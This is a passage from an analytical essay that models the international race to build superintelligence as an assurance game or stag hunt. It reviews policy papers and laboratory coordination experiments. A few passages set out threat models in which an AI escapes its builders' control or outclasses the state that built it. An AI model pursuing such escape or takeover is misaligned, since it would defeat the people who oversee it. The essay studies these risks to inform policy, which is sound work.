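| 50% | −40 | 0 | −45 | −50 | −40 | 5 | Assurance game |

As the risk of disaster rises, greed falls quickly but fear falls slowly, because fear equals (1 − q)W and reaches zero only when disaster is certain. At a 50% risk, a side that expects its rival to race gets −45 by racing and −50 by stopping. Mutual racing is therefore still an equilibrium, even though both sides would much rather stop together.

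This depends on an assumption that the first superintelligence settles everything, so that a second racer adds no danger. The post's author concedes in the comments that the result changes if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause a disaster. Suppose the loser finishes its system too, each system has an independent chance q of escaping control, and either escape is a disaster. Joining a race then adds to the danger, and stopping alone becomes the better reply to a racing rival once q exceeds W ÷ D, which is 11% in the example. The game is an assurance game only when q is between 10% and 11%. Above that it is a harmony game, in which neither side needs to trust the other. If the winner's AI could contain the loser's half the time, the harmony game would begin at 22%. So whether stopping a very dangerous race requires trust depends partly on whether a second runaway AI would matter after a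 first one had succeeded.

The 10% threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose or on who is likelier to win, because both affect only what happens when the rival races. These factors do matter when the danger is low. A favourite with a 70% chance of winning expects to gain from a mutual race if q is below about 4%, so it is in deadlock while its rival faces a prisoner's dilemma. The favourite would then refuse even a perfectly enforced treaty unless the treaty offered it more than a halt.

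### Trading danger against a better agreement

In the model, mutual restraint has a value of zero. It might be worth more if it let both sides enjoy medicines and growth from less dangerous AI systems, or if the abundance that Drexler expects arrived without a race. If mutual restraint is worth V, racing alone is worse than restraint when q is greater than (W − V) ÷ (W + D).

| Value of mutual restraint | Threshold if D = W | If D = 9W | If D = 99W |
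|---|---|---|---|
| −½W (the halt itself is costly) | 75% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| ½W | 25% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.9W | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |

Cooperative payoffs and perceived danger can substitute for each other. With D at 9W, every tenth of W added to the agreement's value lowers the threshold by one percentage point. A government that puts the danger at 3% would prefer mutual restraint if the agreement were worth more than 70% of a win. A negotiator who can't persuade it that the danger is greater can try to improve the agreement's terms instead.

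The risk of losing control does less to discourage racing if the agreement is dangerous too, which it may be, because the terms that make V large probably allow a good deal of AI development. If V is ½W, D is 9W and development under the agreement has a 2% chance of ending in the same disaster, the risk from racing above which cooperation is the better reply to cooperation rises from 5% to 6.9%. The choice depends roughly on how much danger racing adds to that of the agreement.

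Supporters of racing argue that an agreement to slow AI would add little safety, because alignment researchers learn most from studying the most capable systems and may soon need those systems' help. Slowing AI would therefore also slow the work that would make it safe. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents this argument before attacking it. If slowing AI had no other effect on safety, an agreement would only postpone the danger.

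They reply that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers get half as long to work with AI systems at each level of capability. They also point out that many safety techniques are tests, and a test that finds a dangerous system does little good if competition forces the developer to release it anyway. Even perfect alignment would remove only one of the five catastrophes they list. The others are misuse by whoever controls the AI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what they are told. Addressing these four takes laws, treaties or institutions, which more computing power doesn't speed up much.

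### Is disaster worse than winning is good?

The size of D relative to W matters as much as q, but it is harder to settle because it is a value judgment. One commenter on the post argued that winning could be at least as good as a disaster is bad, since the winner might use the resources of the reachable universe to pursue its own values, while the disaster would kill only the people now alive. If D equals W, the threshold is 50%, which is close to Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above half. For the threshold to be well above half, W must be larger than D. If W is twice D, the threshold is 67%.

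The commenter doubted that people in power reason this way, but an ageing leader's hope of living indefinitely could lead him to the same conclusion. If he cares only about his own life, a halt is almost as bad as a disaster, so V is close to −D and the threshold approaches 100%. The post's author answered that government decision-makers aren't thinking about life extension, although laboratory heads may be. The commenter expected governments to start considering life extension at about the same time as the risk of extinction.

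The physicist Arthur Compton was at the other extreme. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton later said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. For him, D was so much larger than any other loss that even a small q was enough to make defeat preferable. Calculations made before the test put the chance close to zero, so officials never had to decide whether they agreed with him.

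### Dangers that follow from the case for racing

So far each side's q has been taken as given. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the usual reasons for racing imply a high q. Katzke and Futerman start from two premises used to justify racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, strong enough to defeat nuclear deterrence, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. From these premises they derive three dangers.

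A race to superintelligence could lead to war. A nuclear power that expects its deterrent to become useless soon has a reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories while it still can, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. A racer could avoid this if its rivals hadn't realised what superintelligence would mean, but then they wouldn't be racing. It could keep the project secret, but that is hard when the project needs so much electricity and construction. Its rivals might also hold back because they thought they could win, but that implies a race too close to leave time for safety. Stopping rivals from stealing the work would protect the racer's lead but give them more reason to attack.

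The second danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat every army on Earth could also defeat the army of the state that built it. It would also have to outclass the other advanced AI systems of its day, which suggests a very sudden jump in ability, perhaps because AI had started to automate AI research. Methods of control that worked before the jump might fail after it, and there would be little time to develop new ones.

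The third danger is the concentration of power at home. The company, official or agency controlling the AI would have the same advantage over its fellow citizens as the state had over its rivals, and a secret, rushed project would have little democratic oversight. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory could destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

A racer has to avoid all three dangers. If each had an independent 21% chance of ruining the result, the racer would succeed less than half the time, which is enough to make restraint preferable even when D equals W. But the third danger lowers T only if the player is the nation, since a leader who expects to be in command might see it as a benefit.

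Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game, but their payoff table seems to contain a slip. It gives each side 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but 2 to a side that cooperates alone and 0 to the side that defects against it, which makes it a harmony game. According to the text beside the table, if one side defects, the other does better to defect too, so the last two entries should be swapped, giving 2 for defecting alone (T) and 0 for cooperating alone (S). With that correction, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will.

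They use this to argue that treaty inspections could be far from perfect, because the level of trust required falls as the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection widens. But their own description of what states want leads to a less reassuring conclusion. For a state that cares only about survival, a safe win is worth no more than a safe agreement, so both score 0, and extinction or complete subjection scores −1. Let q now cover all three dangers. A state that races alone has an expected loss of q. A state that restrains itself alone loses 1, because its rival's success and its rival's disaster are equally bad for it. In a mutual race, a state survives only by winning safely, so its expected loss is (1 + q) ÷ 2.

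Compared with racing, restraint therefore raises a player's payoff by q if the rival restrains and lowers it by (1 − q) ÷ 2 if the rival races. The critical belief is (1 − q) ÷ (1 + q).

| Combined danger (q) | Critical belief |
|---|---|
| 10% | 82% |
| 30% | 54% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 11% |

Any risk of losing control is enough to make the race an assurance game, so Katzke and Futerman can reach their conclusion without taking a position on how likely that is. But the modest amount of trust that cooperation requires in their table assumes an 80% chance of catastrophe. At 10%, cooperation requires more trust, so a treaty needs good inspectors.

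One of their examples is close to this. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States stops. A state that regards Chinese dominance and extinction as equally bad will go ahead, and would stop only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

### A leader, a laggard and a pause

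Real rivals are seldom equally capable, so Roussel and colleagues let one side lead. Their model includes the winner's advantage, the harm from a disaster (C, expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe win), and two other variables. The capability gap is the front-runner's lead, measured by such things as computing power and research progress. Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the more capable side wins.

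Together, the four variables produce four regions. In "preemption", both sides race, whatever they think of the likely result. "Trust" is the assurance game, which has two equilibria. In "safe harmony", both sides pause. In "subversion", the front-runner pauses while the laggard races.

The table uses their formulas to show where each region lies when the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. The first column gives the front-runner's chance of winning when the two sides take equal care.

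| Front-runner's chance | Both race | Only the laggard races | Two equilibria | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

Without trust, a race is hardest to stop when the competitors are evenly matched. As the gap between them grows, the region where trust decides the result shrinks. It disappears once the front-runner's chance of winning passes 79%, and subversion takes its place.

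The laggard races alone because it has so little to lose. When the front-runner has an 88% chance of winning if both sides are careful, the laggard has a 12% chance, which it can raise to 38% by cutting safety while the front-runner pauses. The front-runner still pauses because it prefers a 62% chance of winning safely to a better chance of winning a dangerous race. In this region, reassuring the laggard about the front-runner's intentions achieves nothing, because the laggard already expects the front-runner to pause. Giving the loser a larger share of the prize would help more.

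Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for equal rivals to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, though, one side always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects the outcome. More luck makes caution more attractive because sprinting then gives a side less of an advantage.

The same feature affects what a moratorium means. When both sides pause, each still has its usual chance of a safe win, so the pause is closer to a race run with perfect care than to a halt. If a halt gave neither side anything, racing against a paused rival would stay attractive until C reached 5.7 instead of 1.6. The threshold W ÷ (W + D) also gives 5.7 for a danger of 15%, so the two models give the same result for a strict halt.

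Roussel and colleagues chose that 15% as a judgment between figures from surveys of AI researchers, and it covers more than extinction. The median estimate for human extinction is often around 5%, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. An older survey found an average of 31% for bad or extremely bad outcomes. In the model, the 15% sets both the danger a side creates and the speed it gains by giving up safety. At 5%, the thresholds for equal rivals become 2.9 and 5.2. The lower danger makes a lone sprint harder to deter, but the smaller gain in speed makes it easier for a side to pause while its rival races.

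### Which payoffs the danger reaches

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game by changing one payoff at a time. At first, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraining alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 to account for catastrophic risks. They then lower racing alone to 3 because AGI may not let its owner dominate everyone else, since rivals can steal an AI system, copy its methods or sabotage the project before the lead becomes decisive. They say racing is no longer the dominant strategy at this point, although it is still as good as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one. The game becomes an assurance game only when the benefits of cooperation raise mutual restraint to 5.

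The paper tells readers to look at the order of the payoffs and ignore their size, but the order doesn't show that the danger in the first step affects only mutual racing. If a lone racer can also lose control of its AI, as the paper argues elsewhere, then T, the payoff for racing alone, should fall at the same time. In the threshold model, that fall alone is enough to change the game. A footnote adds that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would widen the difference further, but the tables leave this out.

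In the model of Abraham and colleagues, both countries bear the cost c as soon as either accelerates. How large c must be to create an assurance game depends on how much accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first. If it raises the chance from 50% to 80%, c must exceed 30% of the difference in value between coming first and second. If it raises the chance to just 60%, c must exceed only 10% of that difference.

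*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, builds up a series of games between the United States and China. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds AGI "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the competition worse. The final model adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology, and these risks could make it worthwhile for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation.

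### What people say about the danger

If the threshold is around 10%, the decision-makers' beliefs about the risk matter. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* collects the public remarks of laboratory heads. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both given probabilities of 10% or more for an AI catastrophe. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind dislike the question, but Altman has said that the chance is "not zero" and Hassabis that it is "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible". Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed a 2023 statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not.

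The post concludes that cooperation with China should be possible given the laboratory heads' own beliefs. This is plausible for someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10% and thinks a disaster is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. "Not zero" could mean 1%, in which case a disaster would have to be more than 99 times as bad. None of the laboratory heads has published such a ratio. We can't infer it from what their companies do either, because someone convinced that the game is an assurance game will still race if he expects the others to.

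The evidence on governments is mixed. Roussel and colleagues see a steady rise in official concern, from an American executive order on AI safety in October 2023, through the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed the following month, to a network of national AI safety institutes. But much of that momentum came from one administration. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July had "Winning the Race" in its title and called it imperative that America and its allies win. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but the post's author admits that the speech is hard to interpret from outside. We also can't tell from a speech about the danger how a government weighs it against the fear of falling behind.

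The American public is more worried. According to figures an AI agent gathered for the post, 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. In a Yahoo News/YouGov poll in October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity someday. The Future of Life Institute, which organised that month's call for a prohibition, found that 64% wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction, but comparing that with the 53% doesn't show a trend because one poll asked about concern and the other about likelihood.

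These polls measure q and, loosely, D. They provide little evidence about T, because respondents weren't asked what they would accept if China refused to stop. Voters who want a slower pace might still support racing against a rival they distrust.

### The most optimistic racer

In all of the models above, both sides have the same estimate of the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among their limitations, and Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs to later work. People who study AI disagree widely about q, and governments and companies probably do too. A common objection to hopes of mutual restraint is that the most optimistic participant will set the pace.

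The threshold model supports this. Take W = 10 and D = 90 again, and suppose that A puts the danger at 40% and B puts it at 2%. A is in an assurance game and would stop if B did. B is in a prisoner's dilemma, since it expects 8 from racing alone and 0 from mutual restraint, so B races. Once B races, A expects −36 if it joins in and −42 if it doesn't, so A races too. Both sides therefore race, just as they would if A shared B's estimate of the danger. Adding participants would raise the chance that at least one of them was an optimist.

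The optimist's estimate of the danger is the one that counts, and it is also likely to be too low, because the lowest of several developers' honest estimates usually is. People who believe AI is very dangerous are probably less inclined to start or lead companies that build it, which would lower estimates within the industry further.

The objection is weaker where the optimist depends on others. An optimist that lacks the chips or skilled researchers to build superintelligence alone doesn't control the pace. B may become less optimistic if both sides see the same evidence of trouble, and Abraham and colleagues think coordination depends on both countries coming to agree on how great the danger is. A could also change B's payoffs directly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang under which states would threaten to sabotage any rival's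 bid for superintelligence. The threat would lower T for B no matter how safe B believed its AI to be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum aren't sure this would be wise, because a misjudged threat could lead to war and progress in chips and algorithms would gradually make large, visible data centres unnecessary.

A might do better to pay B for restraint. B would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone if an agreement gave it more than 8. If A paid B 9, A would get −9 instead of the −36 it expects from the race, and it would still prefer keeping the agreement to racing alone, which it values at −30. Both sides would then be in an assurance game even though they still disagreed about alignment. But the payment would reward B for its optimism, so a government that privately put the danger at 20% would have a reason to announce 2%.

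## Choosing between the safer and the better equilibrium

Suppose both sides think racing is dangerous enough, or an agreement valuable enough, that they prefer mutual restraint (R) to racing while the other holds back (T). Neither is fully sure what the other will do, so each has to decide how likely its rival's restraint must be before holding back is worth the risk.

### How much confidence restraint requires

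Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will restrain. If A restrains, it gets R with probability p and S otherwise, which averages pR + (1 − p)S. If A races, it averages pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is better when

p × (R − T) > (1 − p) × (P − S).

R − T is what A loses by racing against a restrained rival (greed with its sign reversed), and P − S is fear. Solving for p gives the critical belief:

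p* = (P − S) ÷ ((R − T) + (P − S)).

In the running example T is 5, P is 1 and S is 0, so fear is 1 and only R affects the result.

| R | R − T | P − S | Critical belief (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 91% |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 67% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| 50 | 45 | 1 | 2% |

Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium as soon as R passes 5, but at R = 5.1 a government would have to be 91% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. At R = 10, a one-in-six chance that the rival will hold back is enough. However large R gets, the required probability stays above zero as long as fear is positive.

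The formula contains no R − P, so it doesn't matter directly how much better mutual restraint is than mutual racing. Suppose B's restraint is worth an extra 100 to A whatever A does, perhaps because B's system is the one A fears most. R then rises from 6 to 106 and T from 5 to 105. Mutual racing is still worth 1, and the critical belief is still 50%. *The Manhattan Trap* bases its optimism about inspections on the claim that the critical belief falls as the gap between the two equilibria widens. That is true if R rises while T stays the same, or if P falls while S stays the same. It is false if R and T rise equally, or if P and S fall equally.

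The agreement that Aarne and Petrie modelled can be an equilibrium and still require each side to be very confident that the other will comply. With their illustrative numbers and a 70% chance that the first side to cheat wins, the agreement is stable by their condition, because R is 1 and T is 0.95. But P is 0.68 and S is 0.41, so a side loses about five times as much by complying when its partner cheats as it does by cheating when its partner complies. Each side therefore has to be at least 83% sure that the other will comply. If faster detection cut the first cheat's chance of winning to 60%, that threshold would fall to 42%. The agreement is an equilibrium whenever the first cheat's chance of winning is below 74%, but a side that thinks its partner is equally likely to comply or cheat will stay in only if that chance is below 62%.

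### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed the standard vocabulary for this problem in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one that every player prefers. In an assurance game it is always mutual restraint, because R is greater than P.

In a symmetric two-player game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best for a player who thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back. Mutual restraint is therefore risk-dominant when the critical belief is below 50%, which is the case when R + S > T + P, and mutual racing is risk-dominant when the critical belief is above 50%. In the running example, when R is between 5 and 6, mutual restraint is the better equilibrium but mutual racing is the safer one. When R is above 6, mutual restraint is both better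 and safer.

In practice, the options range from a full moratorium through various slowdowns to an all-out sprint, and the same idea applies. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) defines a version for games with many choices. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player does best by playing its part whenever it believes the others will play theirs with probability at least p. In a game with two choices, the critical belief is the lowest p for which mutual restraint is p-dominant.

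### When the danger is great enough to outweigh doubt

In the loss-of-control model, a safe win is worth W, a disaster −D and a halt 0, and q is the chance that the winner loses control. R − T equals qD − (1 − q)W, and P − S equals (1 − q)W. These add up to qD, and the critical belief is P − S divided by that sum, or (1 − q)W ÷ (qD). If D is 9W, this equals (1 − q) ÷ (9q).

The game becomes an assurance game at q = 10%, where the critical belief is 100%. The critical belief falls to 50% at q = 2/11, or about 18%. Between 10% and 18%, two governments could sign a treaty that neither had reason to break first, but each would still race if it thought the other had a 50% chance of keeping it.

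So far, the loss from a safe defeat has equalled W, the gain from a safe win. Many people who favour racing think defeat would be far worse. If the loss is 3W, a mutual race with even chances has an average payoff of −W when the outcome is safe, compared with −3W for a side that stops alone. Fear doubles to 2(1 − q)W, but R − T doesn't change, so the game still changes type at 10%. In the last column of the table, defeat is as bad as disaster, which is roughly how a state that cares only about its survival would see it.

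| Loss-of-control probability (q) | p* if defeat costs W | If defeat costs 3W | If defeat costs 9W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% | 77% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% | 80% |
| 25% | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| 50% | 11% | 20% | 38% |
| Restraint is risk-dominant above | 18% | 25% | 40% |

Fear of losing doesn't affect whether a treaty could hold between sides that trusted each other, but it greatly affects how much trust they need. Two advisers might agree that the danger is 20%, that a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that the rival is 60% likely to comply. The one who thinks defeat costs W would recommend restraint, while the one who thinks it costs 3W would narrowly favor racing. An assurance that the losing side would keep its territory and government might sway the second adviser as much as better evidence about AI risk.

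### Which equilibrium should rational players expect?

The game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a version of the stag hunt in which the two rules conflict sharply. In it, R is 9, T is 8, P is 7 and S is 0. Mutual restraint is best for both players, but the critical belief is 7/8, so restraint has the higher expected payoff only if a player thinks the other is more than 7/8 likely to restrain.

Harsanyi and Selten originally ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance. They argued that risk matters only when players are uncertain what the others will do, and that rational players have no such uncertainty if one equilibrium is best for everybody. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, explain why most game theorists find this argument unsatisfying. Each player has a reason to restrain only if it expects the other to, and nothing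 in the standard assumptions breaks this circle. Harsanyi and Selten added a principle that players choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but conceded that this was a stopgap.

The same circular reasoning appears in Hi-Lo, a game where the answer seems obvious. Two players each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Almost everyone chooses High, yet standard theory gives no reason to. Gold and Colman explain this by team reasoning, in which people ask "what should we do?" and then do their part. Team reasoning would also select mutual restraint in Aumann's game, provided each player knew that the other was reasoning the same way.

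Governments that describe each other as adversaries are unlikely to meet that condition. Goodwill alone wouldn't be enough either. If the players in Aumann's game gave each other's payoffs the same weight as their own, an outcome where only one of them raced would be worth 4 to each, the average of 8 and 0. Mutual racing would still be worth 7, so it would remain an equilibrium.

The simplest argument for risk dominance is that a player that doesn't know what its rival will do should treat racing and restraint as equally likely. In Aumann's game, racing then averages 7.5 and restraint 4.5. Gold and Colman reject this argument because the rival is reasoning too. If A were right to assume even odds, B could work out that A will race and would then certainly race too, which contradicts A's assumption.

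Risk dominance has a better defence that doesn't require either side to believe the odds are even. In Aumann's game, a side will abandon mutual restraint if it thinks the other is more than 12.5% likely to race, but it will abandon mutual racing only if it thinks the other is more than 87.5% likely to show restraint. Since governments are rarely that sure of each other, mutual racing is much easier to sustain, however they form their beliefs.

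### Selection by trial and error

Two papers from 1993 arrive at the risk-dominant equilibrium without assuming that players reason carefully. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a finite population whose members play the same game repeatedly. Choices that are doing well become more common, and occasionally a few players switch at random, which is called mutation. When mutations are very rare, the population spends almost all its time at one equilibrium, which is the risk-dominant one in symmetric games with two choices and two equilibria like these.

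Over a long enough time, the population settles on the equilibrium that takes more simultaneous accidental switches to leave. Take 100 players with the payoffs of the running example and R at 10. If everyone is racing, 17 players have to switch by accident at the same moment before restraint becomes the better reply for the rest. If everyone is restraining, 83 have to switch before racing becomes the better reply. Seventeen simultaneous accidents are very unlikely, but 83 are far less likely, so the population settles on restraint. With R at 5.5, it takes 67 accidents to leave racing and only 34 to leave restraint, so the population settles on racing.

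In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), the economist Peyton Young models players who look at a sample of recent games and choose the best reply to it, with occasional mistakes. He gets the same result for games with two players and two choices each, as long as each player's sample is a small enough part of the record.

Both results assume that accidents are about as likely at one equilibrium as at the other. If players content with mutual restraint experiment less than players stuck in a costly race, counting accidents is no longer enough to tell which equilibrium lasts. The waiting times can also be implausibly long. If each of the 100 players has a 1% chance of switching at random in any round, 17 switches in the same round happen less than once in a thousand trillion rounds. Both results also assume many players who react to the past and never plan or negotiate. That might describe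 how hundreds of companies settle on a norm for testing their models, but it poorly describes two governments that may make the critical choice once.

### Why a promise to restrain may mean nothing

Governments can also talk to each other before they choose, but Aumann argued in 1990 that this may not help, even if both prefer mutual restraint. If A intends to race, it would still like B to restrain, because T is greater than P. A would therefore promise restraint whether it meant to restrain or to race, so B learns nothing from the promise.

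T is greater than P in every assurance game as defined here, so the argument always applies to the AI race. The temptation to mislead is also larger than in Aumann's own example, where a player who fools the other gains 1. A racer that fools its rival gains 4 in the running example. In the loss-of-control model it gains (1 − q)W, the value of a safe win times the chance of keeping control.

But in an assurance game, a player who expects to be believed does better to keep its promise. If B believes A and restrains, A gets R by restraining too and only T by racing. Lying makes sense only for a player who doubts that its promise will work and plans to race for its own protection. How often that happens should depend on the critical belief, which is the probability of B restraining above which A does better to keep its promise. It is about 17% at R = 10 and 87.5% in Aumann's game.

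Aumann's argument persuaded Harsanyi. Gold and Colman report that he abandoned the payoff-dominance principle in a footnote to the paper that introduced his replacement for the 1988 theory. Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, measures how strong each player's incentive is to make each choice, and uses this to estimate how likely each equilibrium is to emerge. The theory selects the most likely equilibrium, which need not be the best one.

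Experiments have tested Aumann's claim directly. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, let one player in each pair send a message about their intended choice. When senders wrote the message before choosing, players cooperated 94% of the time after a message announcing cooperation, compared with 35% when there was no communication. Messages were much less credible when senders had already chosen. People seem to treat an announcement as a commitment if the decision is still open, but as an attempt to persuade if it has already been made. A government that pledges restraint after starting a crash programme has the same credibility problem, as does one whose rival merely suspects it has started one.

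Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found more support for Aumann. They compared games in which a player who plans to race doesn't care what the rival does with games in which that player strictly prefers the rival to cooperate. Talking moved players towards the better equilibrium, but agreements were more fragile in the second kind of game. Together the two experiments suggest that unenforced promises can help even under Aumann's conditions, but that their effect depends on the payoffs and on when they are made, which is weak support for a treaty without inspections.

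### Stag hunts in the laboratory

In most early experiments without communication, players failed to reach the better equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues (1992) had 30 subjects play 22 rounds of a game with a critical belief of 80%, each meeting every other member of the group twice. The great majority chose the safe option, and the experimenters concluded that "coordination failures always occur".

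Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled the data from this and seven other stag hunt experiments, with 970 subjects in all. In the three experiments that used games equivalent to Cooper and colleagues', 41% of subjects cooperated in the first round and 13% in the eighth. In two games from Clark and colleagues' experiment, with critical beliefs of 87.5% and 75%, about half the subjects cooperated in the first round and none did in the eighth.

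Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) showed experimentally that the critical belief doesn't explain everything. They designed three games with the same critical belief, 80%, and had 64 subjects play each for 75 rounds. The cooperation rates below come from the pooled data, which for the last row also include an identical game from another experiment.

| T | R | P | S | Average loss from cooperating at even odds | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 8 |
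|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 45 | 40 | 0 | 15 | 53% | 31% |
| 40 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 7.5 | 70% | 55% |
| 42 | 45 | 12 | 0 | 4.5 | 75% | 71% |

(In the first game T is below P, so it is a stag hunt in the broad sense but not quite an assurance game as defined here.)

Cooperation lasted longest in the third game, where players lost the least by guessing wrong, presumably because they had less reason to learn from their disappointments. If that is the explanation, cooperation would be harder to sustain in an AI race, where a wrong guess could do enormous harm. But the third game also has the worst payoff for mutual racing compared with mutual restraint, 12 against 45, so its players may have persisted because they had more to gain by succeeding. The same would be true in a race that both sides expect to end in disaster. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

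Across the eight experiments, cooperation was risk-dominant in only two games, and in both, at least 96% of subjects were cooperating by round eight. In the other games, some sessions ended with everyone cooperating and others with nobody cooperating. This suggested that risk dominance, meaning a critical belief below 50%, might be enough to produce cooperation, although it wasn't necessary.

Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment to check. In the main version, 70 undergraduates at Brown University played 16 games at once for 15 rounds, with a new anonymous partner in each round. Mutual cooperation paid 90 points and mutual refusal 60, while T and S varied. Participants received $10 plus $35 for every 100 points they earned in one randomly chosen game. Eight of the games had T above P, as in an AI race.

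| T | S | Critical belief | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 40 | 44% | 73% | 84% |
| 65 | 30 | 55% | 56% | 36% |
| 65 | 20 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 65 | 10 | 67% | 44% | 10% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 30 | 86% | 51% | 21% |
| 85 | 20 | 89% | 39% | 11% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

Cooperation grew over time only in the one game where it was risk-dominant. But the rows aren't ordered exactly by critical belief. Half the students were still cooperating at the end of the game with a critical belief of 80%, compared with 36% in the game where it was 55%. The 80% game stands out because students lost only 20 points when their partner let them down. In the least promising game, in the last row, cutting T by 20 points raised final cooperation from 9% to 10%, while raising S by 20 points raised it to 21%. If governments respond in the same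 way, protecting the side that stops alone would do more for an agreement than reducing the gain from cheating.

Risk dominance wasn't always enough to produce cooperation either. In another of the 16 games the critical belief was 43%, yet cooperation rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. The students' attitudes to risk don't explain these differences. Another 70 students earned chances of winning a fixed $35 instead of cash in proportion to their points. This should remove the effect of risk aversion, but they behaved almost identically.

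Cooperation also depended heavily on the setting, however. When groups played only the game with T at 65 and S at 20 in every round, cooperation rose to high levels. When students played it alongside 15 other games, only 20% were still cooperating at the end. Students in the 16-game version also cooperated more in a game, at least in the first round, when the games next to it on the screen were more favorable to cooperation. Rival governments also play several games at once, over trade, territory and technology, so a dispute in one might harm talks on AI even if it didn't change the payoffs in the race. Giving players five choices instead of two made little difference, which is somewhat reassuring for models that reduce AI policy to restraining or racing.

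### From students to governments

None of this measures how confident a government would be in its rival. Some features of an AI race make that confidence harder to establish than in the laboratory, and others make it easier. Students know the exact payoffs and know that their partner sees the same table, whereas governments have to estimate their own payoffs and may be wrong about each other's. But governments can, to some extent, inspect each other's work and penalise a partner who let them down, which students can't do.

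The stakes are the most obvious difference. A student in the Brown experiment who trusted the wrong partner could lose at most $17.50, and the average payment was about $34. Nobody knows whether people would respond in the same proportion to the risk of conquest or extinction. Repetition matters almost as much. Most of the collapse in cooperation came after several rounds of disappointment, so if a race to superintelligence happens only once, the much higher first-round figures may be the better guide. But governments already have a history with one another. *How large looms the ghost of the past?* reports a stag hunt experiment that randomly assigned players a good or bad record. It confirmed that a bad record makes later cooperation harder, although less so than earlier studies had implied. Those studies had compared groups that fell into bad habits on their own, partly because of their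 members' attitudes to risk.

People also differ in ways that a payoff table leaves out. Marginal Revolution's *Is it harder for high-caste men to coordinate?* (2014) describes an experiment in India by Brooks, Hoff and Pandey, in which high-caste and low-caste men repeatedly played a stag hunt. High-caste men reached the better equilibrium significantly less often than low-caste men. After cooperating with a partner who didn't, they were 29 percentage points less likely to try again. The researchers attribute this to how the men interpreted being let down, which is a reason to worry about leaders who would find a broken agreement humiliating. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, found that people who take the risky, cooperative option in a stag hunt are also more likely to cooperate in longer games with repeated encounters. If officials have similar habits, the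 outcome could depend on who is in office when the payoffs alone don't determine it.

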